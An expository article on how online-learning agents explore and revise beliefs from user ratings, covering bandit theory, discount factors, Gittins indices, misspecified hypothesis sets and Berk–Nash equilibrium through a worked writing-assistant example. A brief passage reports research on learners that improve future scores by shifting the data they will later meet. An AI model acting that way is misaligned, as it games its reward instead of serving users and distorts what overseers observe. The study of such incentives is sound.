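# Exploration and belief revision in long-horizon agents that learn online from user feedback with a wrong model of user preferences

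## How an agent learns from its users, and three ways it can be wrong about them

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly chooses an action and observes what follows. Most agents in commercial use stop learning at release, and their developers retrain them when performance drops. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls this practice train-then-fix. An agent that learns online keeps learning after release from its users' ratings, choices and corrections, so it can come to suit each user better than an agent that stopped learning at release could. But users react only to what the agent shows them, so its actions determine which data it gets.

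An agent with a wrong model of its users may therefore collect feedback that doesn't correct the mistake. This depends on the kind of mistake and on how much the agent values future reward, because testing its model sacrifices some reward now for a benefit that comes only later. Statisticians and economists studied this problem before language models existed. In the statisticians' version, the bandit problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. In the economists' version, a seller must set a price without knowing demand.

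### Belief, action, feedback, belief

In each round of learning, the agent acts on its belief, which assigns a probability to each picture of the user that it considers possible. The user responds with feedback, and the agent shifts probability towards the pictures under which that feedback was likely. The next round starts from the updated belief.

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example with two coins of unknown bias. At each step the agent chooses a coin, tosses it and sees heads or tails. Its belief about each coin consists of a heads count and a tails count, which both start at 1. It estimates the chance of heads as the heads count divided by the sum of the two counts. After three heads and one tail from coin 1, the estimate for that coin is 4/6. The estimate for coin 2 stays at 1/2 until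 the agent tosses that coin.

Now take a writing assistant that answers each request with a short, a medium or a long reply and then sees a rating, good or bad. It considers two pictures of its user possible. Either the user wants brevity or the user wants detail, and the assistant expects good ratings with these (invented) probabilities:

| | Short reply | Medium reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
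| User wants brevity | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| User wants detail | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The two rows are the assistant's hypothesis set, which contains every description of the user's preferences that it gives a probability above zero. The numbers in the cells come from its feedback model, which is its assumption about how preferences produce ratings. Here the assistant assumes that users give good ratings to the replies that serve them well.

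An agent can realistically be unsure how long a user wants its replies to be. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 replies from 21 language models, rated by 1,396 people in late 2023. Longer and shorter replies to the same prompt drew different ratings, although the survey before the ratings never asked about length. People differed consistently in how much weight they gave length. Their stated priorities (factual, creative, safe and so on) did not predict that weight, but their written requests for shorter or longer answers did track it. The individual weights were hard to estimate from a median of six conversations per person, so an assistant that relies on ratings alone will probably learn them slowly.

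Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 on each hypothesis, detail and brevity, then sends a long reply and gets a good rating. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance of a good rating for a long reply under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Detail gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and brevity gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so after rescaling, the probability that the user wants detail is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. This new belief, the posterior, becomes the starting belief, or prior, for the next round, and a second good rating for a long reply would raise it to about 0.94. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) writes the rule as this kind of recursion for an assistant that recommends flights.

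A medium reply, by contrast, doesn't change the agent's beliefs, because a good rating for it has the same probability in both rows. No rating can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero, because zero times anything is zero.

The flight task comes from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025). Its Bayesian assistant began by treating 624 kinds of user as equally likely. It picked the user's preferred flight out of three 58% of the time after one round of feedback and 81% after five. Most of the language models tested barely improved after the first round, so Bayes' rule is more a standard for judging such models than a description of how they learn. The task is also easier to learn from than most, because the user names the right flight at the end of each round whatever the assistant recommended. The assistant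 therefore learns as much after a bad recommendation as after a good one. The writing assistant gets a rating only for the reply it sent, not for the two it didn't send.

### What a test is worth

A good rating has a payoff of 1 and a bad one 0, and a step is one reply with its rating. Under the 50–50 belief, a long or short reply has an expected payoff of 0.5, and a medium reply has 0.6. An undecided assistant that considers only the next rating would therefore send a medium reply instead of that first long one.

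The discount factor δ is how much a payoff one step later counts relative to one now. A payoff two steps later counts δ², and so on. Economists often use the discount rate r instead, with δ = e^(−r), so a patient agent has δ near 1 and r near 0. A myopic agent has δ = 0 and counts only the present step. (Machine-learning papers usually write γ for δ, and some confusingly call it the discount rate.) A payoff of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. It is 10 steps for δ = 0.9 and 100 for δ = 0.99. The horizon is only a rough cutoff, since at δ = 0.9 a payoff ten steps away still counts for about a third of one now. Kumar and colleagues consider the limit of a patient agent and score a long-lived agent by its average reward over an endless run, so no finite number of poor replies lowers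 the score.

Exploration means choosing an action partly for what it will teach, at some cost in expected immediate payoff. For the undecided assistant, the long reply costs 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. What it buys takes a little more working out:

- A good rating, which has probability 0.5, lifts the belief in detail to 0.8. Long replies then have an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.
- A bad rating lowers the belief in detail to 0.2, and short replies then have an expected payoff of 0.68.

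Either way, the assistant expects 0.68 per reply after the test, compared with 0.60 without it. The difference is the value of information, which is the expected gain in later decisions from what an action will reveal, computed with the agent's own beliefs. Over all later steps it adds up to 0.08 × δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. At δ = 0.9 the total is 0.72, seven times the expected loss from running the test. At δ = 0.5 it is only 0.08, which is less than that loss, so the assistant sticks to medium replies. The break-even point is a δ of about 0.56, or somewhat lower if one also counts what the assistant would keep learning from later replies.

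The assistant calculates the value of information from its own beliefs, so the figure of 0.08 depends entirely on the table above. Even if no real user behaves like either row, the assistant will still calculate a value and use it to decide whether to run a test.

### Two horizons

The assistant gains the 0.08 only if it later behaves differently. An agent can plan very far ahead and still not count such gains.

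An agent's horizon can mean how far ahead it plans within a task, or whether it considers how today's feedback will affect what it does later. Only the second gives it a reason to explore for the sake of learning about its users. Suppose the assistant spends forty steps on a grant application, from outline to final check, and the user rates the result at the end. If the assistant plans far ahead within the task, it will accept a slow start for the sake of a better final draft. But if its objective ends with the application, it isn't rewarded for learning something from the rating that would improve the next application.

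*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one discount factor for rewards within an attempt at a task and another for rewards across attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the sum of discounted rewards within a single attempt, or episode. The paper's method, LaMer, trains the agent to maximize g₀ + δ_across·g₁ + δ_across²·g₂, where g₀, g₁ and g₂ are those sums for the first, second and third attempts, and δ_across sets how much the next attempt counts relative to the current one. If δ_across is 0, the agent gets credit only for the first attempt. If it is higher, a failed attempt that reveals something useful gets credit for part of the reward from later attempts.

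As expected, training with LaMer lowered success at the first attempt but raised it over several attempts. On the puzzle game MineSweeper, a small language model trained with LaMer solved 44.1% of boards at the first attempt and 74.4% within three, compared with 52.0% and 55.1% for the best conventionally trained version. An online shopping task showed the same pattern. LaMer also trains the model to write a reflection between attempts, so the difference can't all be attributed to the discount factor. A higher discount factor was not always better, since a δ_across of 0.6 worked best on two of the three tasks and 0.9 worked best on MineSweeper. These agents also faced the same puzzle again after each failure and had a reliable signal of success, which is much more than a user's rating provides.

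An agent may also explore when its training gives it no reason to gather information. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, expected an agent with no explicit bonus for exploring to explore anyway under three conditions: the environment recurs, the agent remembers, and its training credits early information with later payoffs. Removing recurrence or memory eliminated exploration, but removing the third condition, by setting the discount factor across episodes to 0, did not always do so. With that setting, the average score in a small grid navigation game fell from 0.67 to 0.41, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play, but performance in bandit problems hardly changed. They attribute this to the network's choices, which vary while evidence is thin and settle as it accumulates. This resembles Thompson sampling, a method that picks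 each option with the probability that it is the best one. Such variation may produce useful tests, but the agent does not choose them by weighing what each test is worth.

The second horizon cannot always be inferred from the discount factor, either. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners that could improve their future scores by changing the data they would meet later. Ordinary myopic learners mostly did not do this. They could begin to do it when an outer loop copied the best-scoring learners over the worst, although the reward had not changed, because the loop compared results over longer stretches and so reintroduced the longer horizon. In the reverse case, the code-completion tool Cursor Tab updates several times a day on whether users accept its suggestions, but each update maximizes a single-step reward, according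 to Behdin and colleagues. Their description gives no reason for it to run tests on users.

### Three errors

If the undecided assistant's user wants detail, the assistant still sends medium replies because it is myopic. Six in ten get good ratings, and since both hypotheses predict this, its belief stays at 0.5. Long replies would have earned good ratings eight times in ten. The true hypothesis is in the assistant's set, but the assistant never tests it. Economists use the term incomplete learning for settling permanently on a worse action in this way. An agent that was once right may end up in a similar position. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), agents that could ask questions before acting but received no corrections afterwards struggled to drop old beliefs when users' preferences changed, plausibly because a confident agent sees little reason to ask. The arithmetic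 above suggests that more patience would correct the writing assistant's error, since at δ = 0.9 it would have sent a long reply at once. Bandit theory addresses how far that result generalizes.

The second user dislikes both extremes. Short and long replies each get good ratings 40% of the time, and medium ones 60%. Neither row of the table describes this person, because the assistant's designer assumed that users who dislike short replies like long ones. The assistant is therefore misspecified, meaning that its hypothesis set does not contain the truth. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, regard this as a natural condition for any agent that learns the parameters of a simple model, since a simple model rules out most of the ways the world could be. The assistant may not detect the error, because both rows allow for good and bad ratings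 after every kind of reply. No sequence of ratings can rule out either row, and updating can only shift probability towards the one that fits less badly. The myopic assistant, which sends medium replies because it never experiments, happens to give this user the best reply available. A patient one would try to learn which of the two incorrect rows is true by testing long and short replies, which this user rates lower.

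The third user is better served by short replies but tends to rate long ones highly because they look thorough. The hypothesis set includes a preference for short replies, but the feedback model is wrong. It assigns only a 20% probability to a good rating when a user who wants brevity gets a long reply. Each good rating for a long reply multiplies the odds in favour of "wants detail" by four, and each bad one divides them by four. After five long replies, four of them rated good, the assistant wrongly favours "wants detail" by 64 to 1.

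Studies have found gaps between how people rate replies and how much those replies benefit them. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, the replies that people preferred were systematically longer, even where the extra length did not go with better safety-critical quality. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models trained to predict human preferences can score longer replies higher even when the added text helps nobody. An agent can also misread people in ways unrelated to length. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a robot watches a person choose but is wrong about which options the person had. In the extreme case, it updates strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants.

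Formally, one could treat misread feedback as another case of a missing truth by making each hypothesis a preference paired with a habit of rating. In practice, it helps to keep the two problems apart because misread feedback can be harder to detect. Neither row predicts the ratings of the user who dislikes both extremes well, so a careful check of the predictions might reveal the problem. The same check would find nothing wrong with the user who rewards the look of thoroughness, since that user can produce exactly the ratings that the detail row predicts. More patience would not correct the assistant in this case, because it would lead only to more tests, with results in the same ratings that misled the assistant.

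## Patience and exploration when the truth is among the agent's hypotheses

The writing assistant escaped incomplete learning once its discount factor passed about 0.56. Its case was easy because it had only two hypotheses, started undecided between them, and could learn a lot from a single rating. In bandit problems generally, a more patient agent tests more, but for any fixed discount factor below 1, there are beliefs under which it never tests.

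### Where the value of information enters

An agent that plans ahead has to allow for the fact that today's feedback will change the belief on which it acts tomorrow. The standard tool for this is the Bellman equation, which splits a long sequence of decisions into the present one and everything after it. Write b for the current belief, u(b, a) for the expected immediate payoff of action a, and b′ for the belief after the feedback. The highest discounted total that the agent can expect from b is then

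V(b) = max over a of { u(b, a) + δ · E[V(b′)] }

where E averages over the feedback that the agent expects, given its own belief and the action. Splitting the last term shows what a test contributes:

E[V(b′)] = V(b) + (E[V(b′)] − V(b))

The part in brackets is the value of information. It is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learned and do as well as before. For a medium reply it is zero. For a long reply from the undecided assistant it is 0.08/(1 − δ) if no further learning follows, and multiplying by δ gives 0.08 × δ/(1 − δ). A patient agent therefore needs no separate exploration bonus. At δ = 0 the second term is zero.

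Solving the equation can take a lot of computation. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, write it out for a trial in which each treatment is an "arm" of the bandit. As with the two coins, the belief about each treatment is a pair of counts, and solving the equation requires tracking all the pairs jointly. By their formula, planning 100 patients ahead with three treatments requires about 1.1 billion evaluations.

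### How unlikely a better option can be and still be worth a trial

A simpler case can be solved exactly. Suppose the assistant knows that one reply style earns an average reward of s per step, and it has never tried a second style. With probability p, the second style suits the user perfectly and earns 1 at every step. Otherwise it doesn't suit the user at all and earns 0 at every step, so a single trial reveals which is true.

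If the trial succeeds, the agent gains 1 − s at that step and at every later one, which adds up to (1 − s)/(1 − δ). If it fails, the agent loses s once and goes back to the known style. The trial is worthwhile when

p · (1 − s)/(1 − δ) > (1 − p) · s

and solving for p gives

p > s(1 − δ)/(1 − δs)

Postponing the trial gains nothing. The known style provides no evidence about the untried one, so the agent would face the same inequality later. With s = 0.7, the thresholds are:

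| Discount factor δ | Effective horizon | Lowest p at which a trial is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.023 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0023 |

At long horizons the threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the horizon, so a horizon ten times as long cuts the threshold to about a tenth. It stays above zero as long as δ is below 1. An agent with δ = 0.99 and p = 0.01 doesn't try the new style, and after a million replies in the known style its p is still 0.01.

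A low p may be reasonable. If one user in a hundred actually prefers the untried style, an agent that never offers it is making the best choice by its own objective, although that one user permanently gets worse replies. But if p is 0.01 and the true share is thirty in a hundred, the agent loses a great deal by not testing, and its observations will never reveal this loss.

### The Gittins index

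In practice, one trial rarely shows what a user prefers, since a user who likes detail may still rate a particular long reply badly. Gittins and Jones found in 1974 that when options have noisy payoffs, an agent can score each option separately and then choose the one with the highest score.

Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, defines the score by pairing the unknown arm with a known one that gives a fixed reward λ at every step. The Gittins index is the λ at which the agent is indifferent between starting with the unknown arm and starting with the known one. For the all-or-nothing style above, rearranging the threshold gives an index of p/(1 − δ + δp), which is 0.91 at p = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, although the expected reward of the first trial is only 0.5. A decision to stop testing the unknown arm is permanent, because playing the known arm teaches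 the agent nothing about the unknown one.

There is no such simple formula when payoffs are noisy. The counts of successes and failures can grow without limit, and *The Gittins Index* (2025) describes the calculation as nontrivial for this reason. Edwards's software plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. It guesses λ, checks which arm the agent would prefer, and halves the range of candidates, repeating this until the range is narrow enough. It took a little over four minutes to compute the index for 5,151 beliefs. By the formulas of Villar and colleagues, the plan that required 1.1 billion evaluations with the joint Bellman equation needs 4,851 with the index.

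*Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* (Katehakis and Derman, 1985) gives index values for discount factors (δ) of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and Villar and colleagues published them for 0.99. The table below applies these values to a reply style the agent knows nothing about, so every chance of a good rating from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Katehakis and Derman print discounted totals, which the table converts to payoffs per step by multiplying by 1 − δ. At δ = 0 the index is the estimated chance of a good rating.

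| Discount factor δ | Before any rating | After one bad rating | After two bad ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The gap between the index and the estimate measures how much immediate expected reward the agent will give up to learn about an arm. The gap shrinks as evidence accumulates. At δ = 0.99, the index is 0.87 for an arm with no ratings and 0.65 for one with five good and five bad ratings, although the estimate is 0.5 for both. For normally distributed payoffs, *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* proves that the index never falls as the agent's initial uncertainty about the arm grows.

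The result depends on fairly strict assumptions: the arms must be independent, an arm must not change while the agent isn't playing it, the discount factor must be constant, and the horizon must be infinite. A user whose tastes drift violates the second assumption. The writing assistant violates the first, because a good rating for a long reply also lowers its estimate of short ones, so it has to work with the Bellman equation directly. Violating the horizon assumption may matter less in practice. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a finite-horizon case in which the index rule switches to an uncertain arm once that arm's prior mean exceeds about 0.08, while the optimal threshold is about 0.12. In simulations with two arms and short horizons, however, the index rule and the optimal rule behaved almost identically.

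### Incomplete learning by an optimal agent

Suppose medium replies earn good ratings 60% of the time, which the agent knows, and the untried style would earn them 80% of the time. At δ = 0.5 the index of the untried style is 0.56, so the agent never tries it. At δ = 0.9 the index is 0.70 and the agent tries it, but if the first rating is bad, the index falls to 0.50 and the agent abandons the style for good. The chance of abandonment is therefore at least 20%. At δ = 0.99 the agent continues after one bad rating at the start but not after two, so the chance of an immediate exit falls to 4%, though later runs of bad ratings add some risk. In all three cases the agent updates correctly, plans optimally and has the truth among its hypotheses throughout.

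According to *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020), the same problem entered economics through Rothschild's 1974 work on pricing. Rothschild studied a seller choosing from a finite list of prices and showed that even an optimal seller may never learn the demand for its product. In 1988, Easley and Kiefer proved that such a learner's beliefs converge under general conditions, though not necessarily to the truth. They also extended the analysis to much wider ranges of actions, as did Aghion and colleagues in 1991.

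In 1984, McLennan studied a price from which the seller learns nothing. In an example with invented figures, a seller knows that half of all customers buy at $10, but not whether each extra dollar loses 3 or 7 percentage points of customers. Each dollar off gains as many. If the seller thinks the two cases equally likely, the price with the highest expected revenue is exactly $10, where both cases predict the same sales. A myopic seller sets that price, observes sales that fit either case, and sets it again. The best price would have been about $13.33 if each dollar loses 3 points and $8.57 if it loses 7.

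This can happen even if the seller doesn't start at exactly 50–50, because Loertscher and McLennan show that such a belief can attract nearby beliefs. When the seller's belief is slightly off 50–50, the chosen price is slightly off $10, and the seller learns a little from a sale or a refusal. In this example, each customer's response shrinks or increases the belief's distance from 50–50 by about 8%. One step of each kind leaves the belief closer than it began, since 1.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.994. As the belief gets closer, the prices become less informative and the steps shorter. The belief therefore converges on 50–50 with positive probability, and if it started on the wrong side, it never reaches the truth.

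A little patience doesn't remove the trap. The revenue lost by moving away from $10 and the value of what the seller learns both grow with the square of the distance moved, but a small discount factor δ scales down only the value of learning. Loertscher and McLennan prove that, under suitable smoothness conditions, the trap survives for sufficiently small positive δ. A very patient seller instead jumps from one side of $10 to the other without stopping near it. Loertscher and McLennan also suspect that a completely uninformative action is unusual unless the feedback has only two values. Thumbs-up ratings have two values, so an assistant that also reads written comments would probably be less exposed to the trap.

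Fudenberg and colleagues review these models and the bandit literature and conclude that a sufficiently patient agent learns enough to choose the best action with high probability, as long as its hypotheses include the truth. The agent's beliefs may never settle if the truth is not among them.

### How greedy learners fail

A greedy learner always chooses the option that looks best so far. Textbooks have long included examples of greedy learners failing, but Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) found no general theorem in the literature and proved one in *Bandit Social Learning*. In their model, customers arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews of two products, and buy one of them. No customer benefits from their own experiment, so the crowd behaves like a single agent with δ = 0.

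Customers can settle on the worse product because unlucky reviews of the better one don't get corrected. People stop buying it, so its average stays low. Lucky reviews of the worse product do get corrected, because people buy it and its average falls to its true value. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, with some fixed probability, all but a few customers end up with the worse product. Regret, the payoff lost relative to always choosing the best option, then grows in proportion to the number of customers. With the best bandit algorithms, it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

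Moderate optimism reduces the risk without eliminating it. In the model, customers can judge a product by any value within a confidence interval around its average, and the interval's width depends on a parameter η. The failure probability is then at least of the order of e^(−η), up to constants in the exponent, so it falls quickly as the intervals widen but stays above zero for any fixed width. To eliminate it, η must grow with the logarithm of the number of customers. Pessimistic customers do no better than greedy ones, but a small share of optimistic customers greatly reduces the risk because everyone else reads their reviews.

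Banihashem and colleagues cite earlier proofs that greedy learning performs well when users differ enough from one another and payoffs depend linearly on those differences. The variety among users then replaces deliberate experiments. A company that pools feedback from millions of people might benefit from this, but an assistant that learns one person's tastes from their ratings alone has much less variety in its data.

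### Priors under which patience makes no difference

So far, a failed trial has led to only one bad step. Suppose instead that the user abandons the assistant after a bad reply, so a failed trial ends all later payoffs. The trial is then worthwhile only if p/(1 − δ) > s/(1 − δ), which simplifies to p > s because the discount factor cancels out. With s = 0.7, the agent needs a chance of success above 70% however patient it is, just as a myopic agent does.

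*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter defined in 2000, may never explore even when the truth is among its hypotheses. AIXI gives a positive prior probability to every computable environment, updates by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected discounted reward. Its hypotheses therefore include the truth if the world is computable.

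Their construction starts from any computable policy, such as "always send medium replies", and any ordinary prior for AIXI. It adds one environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. This environment gets probability 1/(1 + ε), where ε is small, and the remaining probability is divided according to the ordinary prior. With ε = 0.05, the agent is 95% sure that any departure will end all reward. If receiving the highest possible reward at every step is worth 1, departing is worth at most 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. The agent therefore keeps sending medium replies as long as it expects more than 0.05 from them.

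While the agent follows the policy, no evidence can weaken this belief, because the ruinous environment and the ordinary prior predict the same observations and Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. Leike and Hutter call a prior with this effect dogmatic. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not, in general, of other actions.

The underlying weakness extends beyond contrived priors like this one, which Leike and Hutter present as unlucky or adversarial choices. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that maximizing expected reward under any positive prior leads to too little exploration for asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent to eventually act optimally in whichever environment in its set is the true one. It also notes that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any bandit arm with a positive average reward, even though bandits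 are a problem that a patient agent was supposed to handle well.

### What it takes to learn for certain

An agent must keep trying every arm indefinitely if its average loss per step is to approach zero whatever the truth is, as Villar and colleagues explain. But an agent with a fixed discount factor stops testing an arm once the information it could still gain is worth less than the reward it would give up, and this is the right choice by its own objective.

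One remedy is a horizon that grows over time. With s = 0.7 and p = 0.01, the trial becomes worthwhile once the effective horizon passes 231 steps, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.996. If the horizon grows without limit, it eventually passes the threshold for every p above zero. A growing horizon doesn't help an agent that expects a failed trial to end all future reward, because the discount factor then cancels out.

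The alternative is forced exploration, in which the agent tries each option on a schedule regardless of its beliefs. If it tests the neglected style at replies 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it runs ten tests in the first thousand replies and twenty in the first million. The number of tests grows without limit, but the average loss per reply from testing falls towards zero. Villar and colleagues make a similar compromise for medical trials. In their simulations, the bandit rules gave more patients the better treatment but had little statistical power to detect differences between treatments. They therefore propose fixed randomization for the control treatment and a bandit rule for the other treatments.

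Forced exploration also overrides a dogmatic prior that departing from the usual policy is ruinous. This can help an agent whose prior is wrong, but if such departures are in fact ruinous, the first scheduled test ruins the agent.

### Thompson sampling and optimism

Most practical bandit algorithms do not compute a discounted value of information. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one hypothesis at random according to the agent's current belief and acts as if it were true. Whatever its discount factor, an agent with p = 0.01 therefore tries the new style about once in a hundred replies and has a 99.3% chance of trying it at least once in 500 replies. The seller in the pricing example would charge $13.33 or $8.57, depending on the draw, and never the uninformative $10. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one way to alleviate AIXI's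 failure to become optimal.

Thompson sampling can also test too much. With one reply left, the undecided writing assistant should send a medium-length one. Under Thompson sampling, it sends a short or a long one instead, and has no later reply where it can use what it learns. This is a drawback with users who leave after a few exchanges.

Optimistic algorithms instead judge each option by the highest value that is plausible given the evidence. The best known, UCB1, adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to an option's average payoff, where t is the number of steps so far and n is how often the agent has tried that option. The bonus shrinks with each trial and grows slowly while the agent tries other options, so low early payoffs can't exclude an option forever.

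Optimism and patience are closely related. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proves for normally distributed payoffs that the Gittins index approaches the δ-quantile of the agent's belief about an arm as the discount factor δ approaches 1. An agent with δ = 0.99 thus values an arm at roughly the 99th percentile of what it considers possible. The match is looser for good-or-bad ratings, where an untried style has a 99th percentile of 0.99 but an index of 0.87. Still, the result suggests why a fixed discount factor isn't enough. It corresponds to a fixed degree of optimism, which Banihashem and colleagues show leaves a lasting chance of failure. UCB1 avoids this because its optimism grows with time, much as a Gittins agent's would if its horizon lengthened.

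Thompson sampling can only draw hypotheses that the agent gives positive probability. For the user who dislikes both extremes, the writing assistant would always draw "wants brevity" or "wants detail" and never send the medium reply that this user likes best.

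## What an agent comes to believe when none of its hypotheses is true

The writing assistant can never learn the truth from the ratings of the user who dislikes both extremes, but those ratings still change its belief. In the long run, it usually comes to favor whichever wrong hypothesis predicts the ratings better, and that depends on which replies it sends.

### Data the agent does not influence

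Start with an agent that only watches. It sees independent observations from one unchanging process, and no hypothesis in its set matches that process. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the agent's belief nevertheless ends up confined to a particular group of hypotheses. These are the ones with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the true process. If the true process produces an observation y with probability Q(y), and hypothesis θ gives it probability Q_θ(y), the divergence is

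KL(Q ‖ Q_θ) = Σ Q(y) · ln( Q(y) / Q_θ(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible observations. It is zero if the hypothesis gets every probability right and positive otherwise.

This measure follows from Bayes' rule, as *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) shows for two hypotheses. Each observation y multiplies the odds of hypothesis 1 against hypothesis 2 by Q₁(y)/Q₂(y), so it adds ln(Q₁(y)/Q₂(y)) to the log odds. By the law of large numbers, the average of these additions approaches KL(Q ‖ Q₂) − KL(Q ‖ Q₁). If we call this difference the gap, the odds grow by a factor of roughly e^(t × gap) after t observations, so even a small gap eventually makes the agent almost certain of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence.

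Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, illustrate the theorem with a fair coin. The agent considers four values possible for the chance of heads, and 0.5 is not one of them:

| Hypothesis (chance of heads) | KL divergence from a fair coin |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 |

The belief settles on 0.6. If all four hypotheses start out equally likely, then after 50 heads and 50 tails the odds of 0.6 against the runner-up, 0.3, are about 800 to 1. After three heads and three tails they are only 1.5 to 1. An assistant that sees a handful of ratings per user is therefore still fairly far from the convergence the theorem describes.

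The hypothesis that fits best can be numerically further from the truth than another. If the true chance of heads were 0.9, a hypothesis of 0.81 would fit better than one of 0.98, although 0.98 is closer, because 0.98 understates the chance of tails by a factor of five. The criterion also ignores payoffs, so the agent ends up with the hypothesis that predicts best, which may not lead to the best decisions.

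If the agent has only two hypotheses, 0.25 and 0.75, both have a divergence of 0.144 from a fair coin, so neither fits better. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails, which wanders without settling. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 is unremarkable, and it corresponds to odds of 3^100 to 1. The agent is then virtually certain of 0.75, but later tosses will reverse the lead and make it equally certain of 0.25, and these reversals never stop.

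A standard theorem implies that a Bayesian agent assigns probability 1 to its belief converging. But that probability is calculated from the agent's own prior, which excludes the true process, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the belief will converge.

*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends Berk's result to hypothesis sets that no finite list of parameters can describe. If such a set omits the truth, belief still concentrates near the hypotheses with the lowest divergence.

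### When actions choose the data

An agent that acts can produce an exact tie like the one between 0.25 and 0.75 through its own behaviour, whereas for an agent that only watches, such a tie would be a rare coincidence.

For the user who dislikes both extremes, the divergence of each of the assistant's two hypotheses from the actual ratings (40% good for short and long replies, 60% for medium ones) depends on which replies the assistant sends:

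| Replies sent | "User wants brevity" | "User wants detail" |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.382 | 0.105 |
| Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Long | 0.105 | 0.382 |

After many long replies, a preference for brevity explains the user's ratings better than a preference for detail, because the share of good ratings is closer to the 20% predicted by brevity than to the 80% predicted by detail. For short replies the two predictions are swapped, so after many of them a preference for detail becomes the better explanation.

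Suppose the assistant is myopic and begins almost sure that the user wants detail. It sends long replies, gets lower ratings than it expected, and becomes less confident that the user wants detail. Once that belief drops below two thirds, a medium reply has the highest expected rating. A bad rating divides the odds by four, which is never enough to carry the belief past the range where medium replies look best. The ratings of medium replies don't change the assistant's belief, so it keeps sending them. It ends up sending the right reply while still undecided between two wrong hypotheses.

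If the assistant can send only short or long replies, it never settles on either. While it favours the detail hypothesis, it sends long replies, and the ratings shift its belief towards brevity. It then switches to short replies, and the ratings shift its belief back. In the long run it sends each kind half the time, the mix at which the two hypotheses fit the ratings equally well.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

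Esponda and Pouzo's definition of a resting point covers both versions of the assistant. Let σ(a) be the long-run share of steps on which the agent takes action a. The misfit of a hypothesis θ is then its divergence for each action, weighted by how often the agent takes that action:

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(a) · KL( Q(· | a) ‖ Q_θ(· | a) )

where the sum runs over actions, Q(· | a) is the true distribution of feedback after action a, and Q_θ(· | a) is the distribution that θ predicts. The shares σ are a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ that meets two conditions:

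1. Every action with a share above zero has the highest expected payoff under μ.
2. Every hypothesis with positive probability under μ has the lowest possible K(σ, θ).

The second condition requires only the best predictions available in the hypothesis set, whereas in a Nash equilibrium it would require correct predictions. It applies only to actions the agent takes, since an action with a share of zero drops out of the sum. The hypothesis set is therefore the only limit on what the agent believes about untried actions.

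For the assistant with three reply lengths, always giving the medium reply is an equilibrium supported by a 50–50 belief. The same is true with the user who wants detail, even though the assistant's hypotheses include a correct description of that user. Incomplete learning is thus a special case of this kind of equilibrium, in which the truth is among the best-fitting hypotheses but the agent's actions give it no reason to prefer the truth over the others.

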